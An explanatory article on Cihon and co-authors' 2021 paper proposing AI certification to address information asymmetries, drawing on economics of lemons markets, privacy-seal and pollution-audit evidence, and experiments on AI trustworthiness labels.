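# Cihon and co-authors on AI certification as a remedy for information asymmetries

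## The paper and its argument

*AI Certification* (2021), by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, is an academic paper about how outsiders can know whether developers of artificial intelligence (AI) follow the ethics principles they profess. Such principles were multiplying at the time, but they are easy to publish, and customers and regulators mostly had to take a developer's word that it followed them. The authors propose certification, in which somebody checks an AI system, or the people or organisation behind it, against a set of criteria and attests to the result.

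Peter Cihon worked at GitHub, which hosts software projects, and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance. Jonas Schuett was a doctoral candidate in law at Goethe University Frankfurt and belonged to the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. Seth Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. Their paper appeared in IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society in December 2021 and formed part of an Arizona State University collection on "soft law", meaning guidelines and similar arrangements that are not legally binding. GCRI, in a summary also titled *AI Certification*, described the paper as, to the authors' knowledge, the first research study of AI certification. Partly for that reason, they defined their terms and borrowed findings from management research on older certification programmes, rather than running an experiment,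 and used both to judge seven AI schemes that were running, in development or only proposed.

### Who does what in a certification

Cihon and co-authors define certification as an attestation, made after an assessment, that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. This definition covers university degrees, the Energy Star label on a refrigerator, and the CE mark that many products must carry to be sold in the European Union.

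Cihon and colleagues distinguish five roles in certification. In their example, a corporation (the *applicant*) has built an AI system (the *object*). An independent consulting firm (the *assessor*) examines the system, a government agency (the *certifier*) issues the certificate, and consumers (the *audience*) use the certificate when they decide what to buy.

One party can fill several roles. Someone who takes a professional exam is both applicant and object, and a government agency that does its own inspections is both assessor and certifier. When the applicant is also the certifier, the arrangement is called self-certification and has an obvious conflict of interest, which the authors think audits and legal liability can only sometimes address. Third-party certification relies on an assessment by a body other than the applicant or its customers.

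"Assessment" here can mean anything from a review of the applicant's paperwork to a full audit of its systems, so two certificates that look alike on a product page may reflect very different amounts of work.

### Hidden quality and the used-car market

An information asymmetry exists when one party, here the developer, knows things about a product that other parties cannot see. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of the damage this can do, using second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know from driving their cars how good they are, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. At that price, owners of good cars would rather keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, buyers expect this and offer less, and the next-best cars leave the market in turn.

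Akerlof gives a numerical example. Suppose the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at a single price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price; at a price of 1, for instance, it is worth 0.75 to the buyer. Cutting the price does not help, because quality falls with it, and nobody trades. The market loses the gain from trade, which would have averaged half a unit per car.

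Total collapse depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, trade would go on. This matters for carrying the story over to AI, where products plainly do sell. The more relevant part of Akerlof's argument is about incentives: when buyers can judge only the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, and the individual seller who took trouble gets little of them. A developer that spent months looking for bias in its system would then earn no more than one that did not bother. (Cihon and colleagues cite Akerlof only once, for the point that suppliers can use hidden information to extract wealth without adding any value.)

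Akerlof also named some institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and licences and certificates for skilled workers. AI certification is an attempt to build another such institution.

Cihon and colleagues divide the problems caused by information asymmetries into a *selection problem* and a *monitoring problem*. The selection problem is deciding whom to buy from, as a used-car buyer must. The monitoring problem is finding out, after the deal, whether the supplier is doing what it agreed to do. A hospital that wants a system for reading scans has a selection problem while it compares vendors. If the chosen vendor promised to retest the system after every update, the hospital has a monitoring problem for as long as the contract runs. A single certificate issued before the sale helps the hospital choose a vendor but does little to show whether the vendor keeps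 that promise.

In the management research, the audience for certification is usually customers, but Cihon and co-authors also consider others, including regulators. They suggest that a government might seek international certification of its military AI to show that it complies with humanitarian law. For much more advanced systems, they suggest that rival developers might trust one another more if each could see that the others were taking safety measures. Rivals would not be buying the certified system, but they could respond to a certificate by showing restraint themselves.

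### What outsiders can find out, and when

Some product qualities are harder for buyers to judge than others. Economists start with two easy cases, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) illustrate with clothes and wine in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. A shopper can judge a coat by inspecting it before paying, and a wine by drinking a glass. Many of the qualities people want from AI are like the wine's. Users quickly learn whether a translation tool is fast or a chatbot is pleasant to deal with, so they don't need a certificate for these qualities.

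Certification is for the harder cases, for which the paper has two terms. *Credence attributes* are qualities that outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost. One person dealing with the system may never manage it, but an organised body that gathers enough data can. *Potemkin attributes*, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, are qualities that outsiders cannot establish without inside information. Most concern how the product was made.

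The distinction between credence and Potemkin qualities comes from the economics of food labelling. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, a German working paper on the credibility of certification, based it on whether examining the finished product can reveal the quality. A laboratory can find pesticide residue in an apple, so the absence of residue is a credence quality. Animal welfare is a Potemkin quality because no laboratory test will show how a farmer treated the animals. They credit the idea to Tietzel and Weber (1991).

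When outsiders could in principle expose a false claim, a firm can make itself believable by spending heavily on its reputation, because it would lose that investment if somebody caught it lying. With Potemkin qualities, nobody can catch a lie by testing the product, so a firm risks little by lying and an honest firm can't stand out by its own efforts. Jahn and colleagues argue that certification matters most for these qualities, because inspectors can observe the process while it is going on.

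Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence" for services such as car repair, where the seller is also the expert who diagnoses the fault. The driver can tell afterwards that the car runs, but not whether it needed all that work, so the mechanic is tempted to prescribe too much, as Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. Dulleck and colleagues describe a second usage that developed alongside this one, for qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. Their examples are organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity. Cihon and colleagues follow the second usage but divide it into two categories. All three examples concern how a product was produced, so in the paper's terms they are Potemkin attributes.

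The difference matters because, in Darby and Karni's sense, the customer does not know what to ask for, and no certificate of quality will fix that. An employer can buy a hiring tool certified as fair without needing a hiring tool at all. Dulleck and colleagues tested this older problem in a laboratory market with 936 participants. They found that making sellers liable for supplying too little had a large effect on efficiency, while letting customers verify which quality they had received had at most a minor effect. Because those customers did not know what they needed, the result is weak evidence against certifying qualities that buyers already know they want. It does suggest that better information will not prevent every kind of cheating by experts.

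### Three hard-to-see qualities

The paper's main example of a credence attribute is bias. A person rejected by a lending system can't tell from that one decision whether the system treats groups differently. Someone who can run thousands of comparable applications through the system, or collect thousands of its past decisions, can find out. But if a bank uses the system internally and releases no records, an outside body can't test for bias any better than the applicant can. Bias then becomes a Potemkin attribute, even though the software hasn't changed.

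An assessor can't reliably tell how thoroughly a system was tested before release by observing it in use. Bad behaviour is some evidence that the developer skimped on testing, but a system may behave well because it went through months of trials or because its developer was lucky. To establish what the developer tried, what failed and what it did about the failures, an assessor needs to see its records and probably to talk to its staff.

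Cihon and co-authors classify security inconsistently. The body of the paper lists safety and security against rare or diverse threats as credence attributes, but the summary table of key concepts lists security as a Potemkin attribute. They do not mention the discrepancy, and it may be a slip, but both classifications are defensible because "security" covers more than one claim. Outsiders can attack a deployed system repeatedly and count how often the attacks succeed, but they cannot learn this way who inside the company has access to the model files, or whether anyone checks the access logs.

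Whether something is difficult or impossible to judge from outside therefore depends more on the specific claim than on the quality it concerns, and also on how much access outsiders have. If a certification programme promised "security" without specifying the claim, its assessors would be unsure what evidence to collect. Schuett (2021), in a short summary also titled *AI Certification*, blurs the distinction a little by calling it "difficult or impossible" to judge from outside how biased or explainable a model is, or whether its makers followed certain ethics principles. That is good enough for a general reader, but an assessor has to know which of the two words applies.

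### The argument in five premises

Cihon and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Qualities of AI systems and their developers that matter ethically are hidden from outsiders.
2. An assessor can establish those qualities, and the certificate reports them accurately.
3. The criteria for the certificate serve the ethical purpose of the programme.
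4. The audience rewards certification and penalises failure.
5. Developers therefore change what they do.

If only the first two premises hold, certification still informs people, which has some value even when nobody behaves any better. Cihon and co-authors call a failure of premise 2 symbol-substance decoupling and a failure of premise 3 means-ends decoupling. Premise 4 depends heavily on customer demand when a programme is voluntary. Where the law requires a certificate, legal compulsion can largely replace that demand.

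Premise 5 is partly a conclusion, and its "therefore" depends on an unstated condition. A developer will improve its practices only if that is the cheapest way to get the certificate. If good paperwork is enough to pass the assessment, the developer can earn the reward in premise 4 without changing its practices.

Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. The better hidden a quality is, the more useful a certificate for it would be, but the harder it is for an assessor to check. Jahn and colleagues add that a consumer can hardly judge the criteria behind a quality label or the rigour of the inspection, so the label is itself a Potemkin good. On that view, certification still requires trust, but in a few certifiers rather than many developers, which is an improvement if the certifiers are easier to monitor.

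Cihon and co-authors claim less for certification than their title might suggest. They conclude that it "is not a panacea" and can play a valuable part alongside other tools for governing AI. They leave open how effective certification programmes will be, what they will cost and how well they will survive changes in the technology. The objection that certification cannot make AI ethical by itself therefore does not refute their argument. A successful objection would have to show that a premise fails so often that the certificates mislead more than they inform.

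### How much is really hidden

Cihon and co-authors offer an explanation for premise 1 but no measurements. They write that AI systems are complex and opaque, and that users typically lack the data and expertise to understand them. This was plausible in 2021, and later evidence supports it, at least for the largest developers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) examined outside scrutiny of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They found that how companies build, evaluate and safeguard these systems remains largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Most third-party assessments use only public information and publicly available products, so assessors can rarely learn the exact conditions of a company's own safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that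 give assessors more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence what the assessors examine, when, and what they publish.

Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and the paper was written to argue for more auditing, so there is reason for some caution about their remedy. Their description of the current situation is specific enough that a company could rebut it by disclosing its records.

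Brundage and colleagues argue that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and that it takes an expert to interpret them anyway. If they are right, more disclosure won't fully solve the problem, because some of what matters will stay hidden from the public however willing the developers are. An intermediary who can examine it in private would then be useful.

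The premise is also weaker when the developer lacks the information too. A company knows how much testing it did, but it may have no idea how its system will behave in a rare situation that nobody has tried, and Cihon and colleagues themselves say that methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. In that case developer and customer are equally ignorant, so there is no asymmetry. In Akerlof's model, when both sides share the same estimate of a car's quality, cars keep trading at a price that reflects the estimate, and the market does not unravel. Shared ignorance can still be dangerous, but an assessor cannot resolve it by revealing what the developer already knows. The assessor has to do new research, which is slower and less certain than an inspection.

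How much is hidden also depends on who is looking. A business customer with enough bargaining power can send its own inspectors to a supplier, but Jahn and colleagues note that this is expensive and limits the buyer's flexibility, which is why commercial buyers increasingly rely on certificates too. A private user of a chatbot cannot send inspectors. Premise 1 is strongest for facts about process, such as how a developer tested a system and who could tamper with it, and for audiences who cannot inspect the developer themselves. It is considerably weaker for the behaviour of a system that anyone can try as often as they like.

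## The two ways a certification programme can fail

Cihon and colleagues use *symbol-substance decoupling* for cases where a system holds a certificate (the symbol) without meeting the criteria (the substance), which makes premise 2 false. They use *means-ends decoupling* for cases where meeting the criteria does not advance the programme's purpose because the criteria were poorly chosen, which makes premise 3 false even if the certificate is accurate.

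### How far to trust a certificate

An assessor can certify a system that fails the criteria (a false positive) or reject one that meets them (a false negative). False positives do extra damage because they let developers gain the benefits of certification without changing anything. The paper's AI example is "ethics washing", in which a developer announces ethics principles to improve its reputation but does not act on them. Much ethics washing consists only of a company's claims about itself, without a certificate. The authors think accurate certification could reduce it. Lax certification could make it worse, because empty claims would seem to have passed an outside check.

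How much a buyer should trust a certificate depends on the assessor's accuracy and on the share of systems on the market that meet the criteria. Call that share *s*. Let *t* be the share of these systems that get a certificate, and *f* the share of the others that do. The chance that a certified system meets the criteria is *st* / (*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Suppose ten systems are on the market, and the assessor passes every sound one but also a third of the unsound ones, so that *t* = 1 and *f* = 1/3.

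| Sound systems out of ten | Sound and certified | Unsound but certified | Chance that a certified system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 4, of which half stay out (*t* = 1/2) | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

The assessor is equally lenient towards unsound systems throughout, yet the same certificate is fairly reliable in a good market and usually wrong in a bad one. Put in terms of odds, a certificate multiplies the odds that a system is sound by *t*/*f*, which is 3 when every sound developer applies. A buyer who wants to be 95% sure needs odds of 19 to 1. If four systems in ten are sound, the assessor can then pass only about one unsound system in 28. If one in ten is sound, it can pass about one in 171. So certification has to be most accurate where buyers most need it. (People in a simulated AI market ran into a related difficulty: Erlei, Cau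 and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, found that partial information about quality helped them less when poor systems dominated.)

The last row matters because a voluntary programme can't make sound developers apply. The programme didn't refuse those two systems a certificate, so they aren't false negatives in the paper's sense, but they weaken the buyer's inference just as much. If only a third of the sound developers applied, *t* would equal *f* and the certificate would carry no information. If fewer than a third applied, a buyer should prefer uncertified systems.

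### A seal that worked as a warning

That reversal has happened with the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009) examined these seals in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer, and Microsoft and eBay showed its seal. Edelman, who sat on the advisory board of a company called SiteAdvisor, checked about half a million popular sites against the company's data. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

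By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. In the formula, *t* was less than half of *f*. Most sites with a seal were still fine, but a visitor would have done better to treat the seal as a mild warning. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests.

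TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and charged them up to $7,999 a year. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about members and concluded that none required a change of practice, a revocation or an on-site audit. SiteAdvisor's later tests found nothing wrong with any of the 28 members that held a seal in January 1998, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so reputable early members can keep a seal attractive to worse ones for years.

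TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version appeared, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Any number of the other 88% could still have been false positives. But if every certified site did make changes, the programme may have improved its members' practices even while its seal misled their visitors.

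Part of the problem was TRUSTe's criteria, which did not restrict how much email a site could send or what software it could distribute. A site could therefore follow all the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman's numbers combine failures due to false certificates with failures due to badly chosen criteria, so they can't be used to work out how many members broke TRUSTe's own rules.

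A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, but with so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had requirements of its own. Applications piled up, the programme reported only 631 certificates in all, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

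### The remedies, and where they conflict

Cihon and co-authors gather five remedies from research on older programmes. Assessors should check repeatedly, because a certificate describes the system as it was on the day of the assessment. They should be qualified and independent, and should collect their own evidence rather than rely on the applicant's documents. The process should not be so burdensome that good applicants stay away. Failing should seriously harm an applicant's reputation or sales. Applicants should also have to build the values behind the criteria into their identity and strategy, which makes them more likely to adopt the criteria in earnest.

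Independent evidence lowers *f* and a light burden keeps *t* high, but it is hard to have both. An assessor who reads the test logs, reruns the tests and interviews the engineers will catch more bad systems, but will also take up weeks of the honest developer's staff time. Thoroughness can also mean a queue, as at BBBOnLine. Serious consequences for failing have a similar drawback if the assessor makes mistakes, since a sound developer that fears a wrong verdict may not apply.

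AI adds a further difficulty. Cihon and co-authors describe documentation of training data and model characteristics as perhaps the most mature way to check AI systems. But the developer normally writes that documentation, which makes this method close to the one the authors warn assessors not to depend on.

Some of the variation also comes from applicants, and no assessment procedure can fully control for it. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which firms with higher revenues adopted standards more seriously because they had the resources, and others in which a single firm took some criteria seriously and treated the rest as paperwork.

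### Who pays the assessor

The strongest evidence here comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An auditor could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than the readings should have cost at most of them.

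All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part, and a random half came under new rules. Under these rules, each plant had a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, unannounced, by an independent agency. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new rules. The plants responded by cutting pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors reported more honestly under the new rules, which gave them better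 reasons to.

Two lessons carry over to AI. First, third-party status alone does very little to support premise 2, because the auditors who misreported were third parties by the paper's definition, being neither the plant nor its customers. Second, accurate auditing was achievable, and the air and water got cleaner as a result. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them had the most effect.

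A copy of this scheme would probably achieve less for AI. An agency could return to a plant within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant at the same spot. Repeating an audit of how carefully a company tested a model is much harder, particularly if the two auditors would have chosen different tests. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory. If a voluntary certifier assigned auditors at random, applicants might switch to a more accommodating certifier.

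### Honest certifiers that reveal little

Economic theory gives another reason for caution, even if nobody lies. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled certifiers that find out a seller's quality and then choose how much to reveal. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, if nearly every seller holds the certificate, buyers assume a seller without one is very bad, so sellers will pay for a certificate that only the worst would fail to get. Edelman noted that TRUSTe's low standards fit this prediction.

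Later models weaken the result but do not overturn it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when sellers can invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them an incentive to do so. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) let a good's value to its seller depend on its quality, as a used car's value to its owner does. The certifier's most profitable design still leaves some sellers uninformed about what they are selling and gives the market only part of the information.

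Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Having many AI certifiers instead of one may therefore encourage honest certifiers to reveal more, but competition does not make certifiers honest when the applicant chooses and pays them. Gujarat's auditors competed fiercely on price and often gave the plants they audited false reports.

### The supply of AI assessors

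Premise 2 also depends on having people who can do the work. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the British market for AI "assurance", its word for evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy and communicating the results, at over 524 companies. But independent assessors were a relatively small part of that market.

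techUK, the technology industry's trade association, says in its summary *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Assessors struggle to recruit people who combine machine learning with law, ethics, governance and technical standards, and they mostly have to train auditors themselves. Bourne and Leader report in *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* that, at the time of the roadmap, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses certification bodies, had not accredited any of the existing certifications for AI assurance.

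Limited access is the problem that most directly affects accuracy. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), an assessor may need to see a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company oversees and changes it. The access needed ranges from a few documents to a full "white box" view of the system's inner workings. Companies withhold access because they want to protect commercial secrets, because they fear weakening their own security, or because they do not realise that their systems carry risks. Brundage and colleagues' account of the leading AI companies shows that these problems are not limited to Britain.

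The government decided to start with the people who do assessments, through a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), it considered certifying assessment methods or accrediting whole firms, but judged the market too young for general requirements on firms. UKAS was meanwhile accrediting bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. The government's decision is understandable, but qualifications address competence more than honesty. Gujarat's audit teams misreported even though they had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years.

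### Accurate certificates for the wrong thing

Even a perfect assessor can only check a programme's criteria, so much can depend on what those criteria are. ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, for example, requires an organisation to have environmental objectives, training, documentation, assigned responsibilities and internal audits, but it sets no limit on pollution. Cihon and co-authors argue that well-built programmes can change corporate practice, based partly on *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005), in which King, Lenox and Terlaak followed 7,899 American manufacturing plants from 1995 to 2001.

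King and colleagues compared each plant's toxic waste with the amount expected for its size and industry. They inferred whether a plant had a working environmental management system from the sources of the waste-reducing changes it reported, such as internal audits or a formal scheme for employee suggestions. Certified plants were more likely to have such a system, with an estimate that corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 62%. That is a modest difference given that the standard requires a system, though the indirect measure probably missed many of them. Plants with a system improved slightly the following year, by 0.08 on the study's standardised scale of environmental performance.

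But certified plants were dirtier than their peers, by 0.18 on the same scale. Certification itself brought no significant improvement. The estimate was positive, at 0.06, but it missed the strict significance threshold that King and colleagues had set because their sample was so large. They also warn that most plants had held the certificate too briefly for an effect to be easy to detect.

Cihon and colleagues correctly report that ISO 14001 certification was associated with having a management system, and that having a system was associated with improvement. They leave out that certified plants performed worse than uncertified ones. A buyer could fairly safely infer from the certificate that a plant had a system for managing its waste, but would have been wrong to infer that the plant was clean. The standard did not single out the better performers, although members of the committee behind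 it had told the US Congress that it would.

King and colleagues suggest that this is because dirtier plants have more to gain from a management system and more need to show customers that they are trying. They conjecture that the more directly a standard's practices help adopters, the less the certificate will distinguish the best performers, because weak performers will want it too. The same could happen with a certificate for an AI developer's risk management. If it attracted careless developers and made them more careful, it would do good but be a poor guide to whose system was safest.

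### Rules that defeat their purpose

Cihon and co-authors trace means-ends decoupling to designers who misunderstand what causes the problem they want to solve. They describe three mistakes that follow.

Uniform criteria don't account for differences of place and time. A programme might require every AI system to use a particular dataset because it performs well on demographic diversity. If somebody later publishes a better dataset, certified systems must still use the old one.

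Narrow criteria can move harm elsewhere, which Cihon and co-authors call the "waterbed effect" because pressing down on a waterbed in one place raises it in another. For example, a performance standard may lead developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy. The certificate would accurately record that the system met the standard but omit the environmental cost.

Rigid rules stop people from doing something better. For AI, the paper describes this problem only in general terms, as programmes that claim to cover ethics broadly but enforce simplistic, abstract or restrictive practices. In a hypothetical case, a certificate for hiring software might require one specific test for bias. A developer that found a more revealing test would still have to run the required one, and might not pay for both.

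Cihon and co-authors draw much of this from Wijen's 2014 article *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, which describes a trade-off between compliance and achievement in sustainability standards. Strict, uniform rules make it easier to see who complies and harder to fake compliance, but in a complicated field they can also keep people from doing what the goal requires. A single change can therefore improve a programme's symbol-substance coupling while damaging its means-ends coupling.

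Cihon and co-authors respond to this problem by putting less weight on fixed rules and more on an organisation's culture, so that its staff will do the right thing when circumstances change. This is attractive for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but culture is hard to assess. An assessor can confirm that engineers attended ethics training but has no comparable way to confirm that they internalised it. Loosening the rules to protect premise 3 therefore puts premise 2 at risk.

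Cihon and colleagues note that certification tends to serve its purpose better when it is aimed at a specific niche. A certificate only for hiring tools, or only for medical imaging, could have rules that are both definite and suited to the case. But such rules take more resources to develop, and buyers would have more certificates to tell apart.

Careful drafting can't settle which problems a programme should address. AI experts disagree about whether to concentrate on present systems or much more advanced future ones, and the authors accept that some people will always think a programme works on the wrong issue. Broad wording can hide the disagreement for a while. For example, nearly everyone will support a certificate for "fair" AI until the assessor has to decide what counts as fair. The authors advise designers to consult widely and reconcile the different views. This should reveal such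 disputes before launch, but someone will still have to settle them.

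## Whether customers reward certification and developers respond

Even an accurate certificate with sensible criteria changes nothing if nobody cares about it. Cihon and co-authors expect customers to reward certification (premise 4) and developers to improve their practices in response (premise 5). Researchers have since tested parts of premise 4 in experiments where people choose or rate AI systems. There is much less evidence for premise 5.

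### What the reward has to pay for

Developers usually pay for voluntary certification mainly because consumers, businesses or governments prefer certified systems. Governments can strengthen that incentive without making certification compulsory, and Cihon and colleagues mention tax credits and liability law as ways to do so. For example, a law might require people harmed by a certified system to prove that its developer was careless, but hold developers of uncertified systems liable even if they were careful. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation*, a literature review, reports that financial incentives such as lighter regulation can encourage firms to join self-regulation schemes and comply with them. Peer pressure is also likely to help in small, fairly uniform and closely connected industries, which describes the few companies at the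 AI frontier better than the many that build products on their models.

Some advocates of certification also want to create demand for it. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) proposes a voluntary certificate for "public interest AI" and recommends promoting it through consumer awareness campaigns, favourable rules for public procurement and trade, and official recognition.

A large reward will not necessarily buy much improvement, because some developers may get the certificate without deserving it. Let *R* be the extra profit a certificate brings and *L* the loss from failing the assessment. Meeting the criteria costs *c*, while paperwork that only looks convincing costs *k* and succeeds with probability *f*. If the assessor passes every sound system, a developer that improves earns *R* − *c*. One that bluffs can expect *fR* − (1 − *f*)*L* − *k*. Improving is the better choice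 only if

*c* − *k* < (1 − *f*)(*R* + *L*).

Suppose a certificate is worth €900,000 to a developer and failing costs nothing. If a third of attempts to get certified through paperwork alone succeed, the developer will spend up to €600,000 more on real improvement than it would have spent on paperwork. If nine in ten succeed, it will spend only up to €90,000 more, even though customers reward certification just as much. A higher penalty for failing can make the developer willing to spend more on improvement, but never more than the certificate is worth, because it can choose not to apply.

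### A simulated market for AI

Erlei and colleagues built a small market in which buyers could not easily tell good AI systems from poor ones. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each, judging whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins either way. The ten systems were replaced after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

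Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the condition. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system scored highly, but so did a third of the poor ones, whose weakness was in their training data. A benchmark group of 30 people faced nine poor systems but saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify the good system every time.

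The accuracy scores did not make people use AI more. Across the groups with and without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions to AI when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. But those who saw the scores chose poor systems less often in all three markets. For every ten decisions, they earned 36.4 more coins than those who did not see them where three systems were poor and 23.8 more where six were, or roughly one extra correct answer. Where nine were poor, the gain of 8 coins was not statistically significant.

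This supports premise 4 fairly well, because a developer can be rewarded by winning customers from worse rivals even if the total number of users stays the same. Experience was also a poor substitute for the scores. Participants who saw only names found out after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were poor hardly improved. They guessed too high when poor systems were rare and too low when poor systems were common.

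The benchmark group, which had full information, delegated only 57.7% of decisions, although it could always find a system that was right nine times in ten. This cost participants an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. An excellent certified system may therefore lose business when people rely on their own judgement, as well as when they choose rival systems.

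The experiment tested disclosure of accuracy rather than third-party certificates, so participants did not have to judge whether a certifier was honest or competent. It also could not show how developers would react, because it had no human sellers and the cost of using AI did not depend on its quality.

### Labels on imaginary products

Other researchers have tested labels directly. In an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred labels more strongly when the stakes were high. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments using scenarios from that study. Participants read about a fictional AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, and rated how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label, which was either simple or listed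 the seven requirements of a European Commission expert group.

The table gives the difference between labelled and unlabelled systems, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Second | 232 | With requirements | +2.63 | +2.46 |
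| Third | 846 | With requirements | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The label helped in every experiment, but by widely varying amounts. For the first two, the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. The third is probably the best guide because its British sample approximated the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In that experiment, the average intention to use the system rose from 3.40 to 4.04, from mild reluctance to about neutral. The effect was much the same for music and television recommendations as for job and university applications, so labels may be useful outside high-stakes settings too.

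Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested labels that graded products with a red, yellow or green traffic light. One hundred German speakers rated pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with and without labels. Better grades increased trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and the price people said they would pay. The evidence for these effects is overwhelming, but Pfeuffer reports it as Bayes factors, which measure the strength of evidence rather than the size of an effect. Ratings of the brand did not change, and the data were about 25 times more likely if labels had no effect on those ratings than if they had one. Pfeuffer thinks people may need to see a brand with its label more than once before their view of the brand changes. If the result holds up, a developer can't count on one good label to improve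 the reputation of its other products.

The exception to these positive results is *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025), in which Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much to let an adviser invest. The adviser was a human, an AI with no quality assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a German body well known for inspecting cars) or an AI with a mathematical proof that it would respect the client's preferences. People gave the uncertified AI an average of €51,673 and the certified one €54,454, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The amounts for the three AI advisers did not differ significantly. Neither did trust, which averaged 3.16 out of 5 without a certificate and 3.06 with one.

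Tausch and colleagues also cite a null result for AI certification labels from Wischnewski and colleagues in 2024. The proposed explanation was that a label helps a system people distrust but adds nothing once they trust it enough. This doesn't easily explain the difference between the robo-advisers and the British experiment's labelled systems, because trust without a label was slightly above the middle of the scale in both, although the questionnaires differed.

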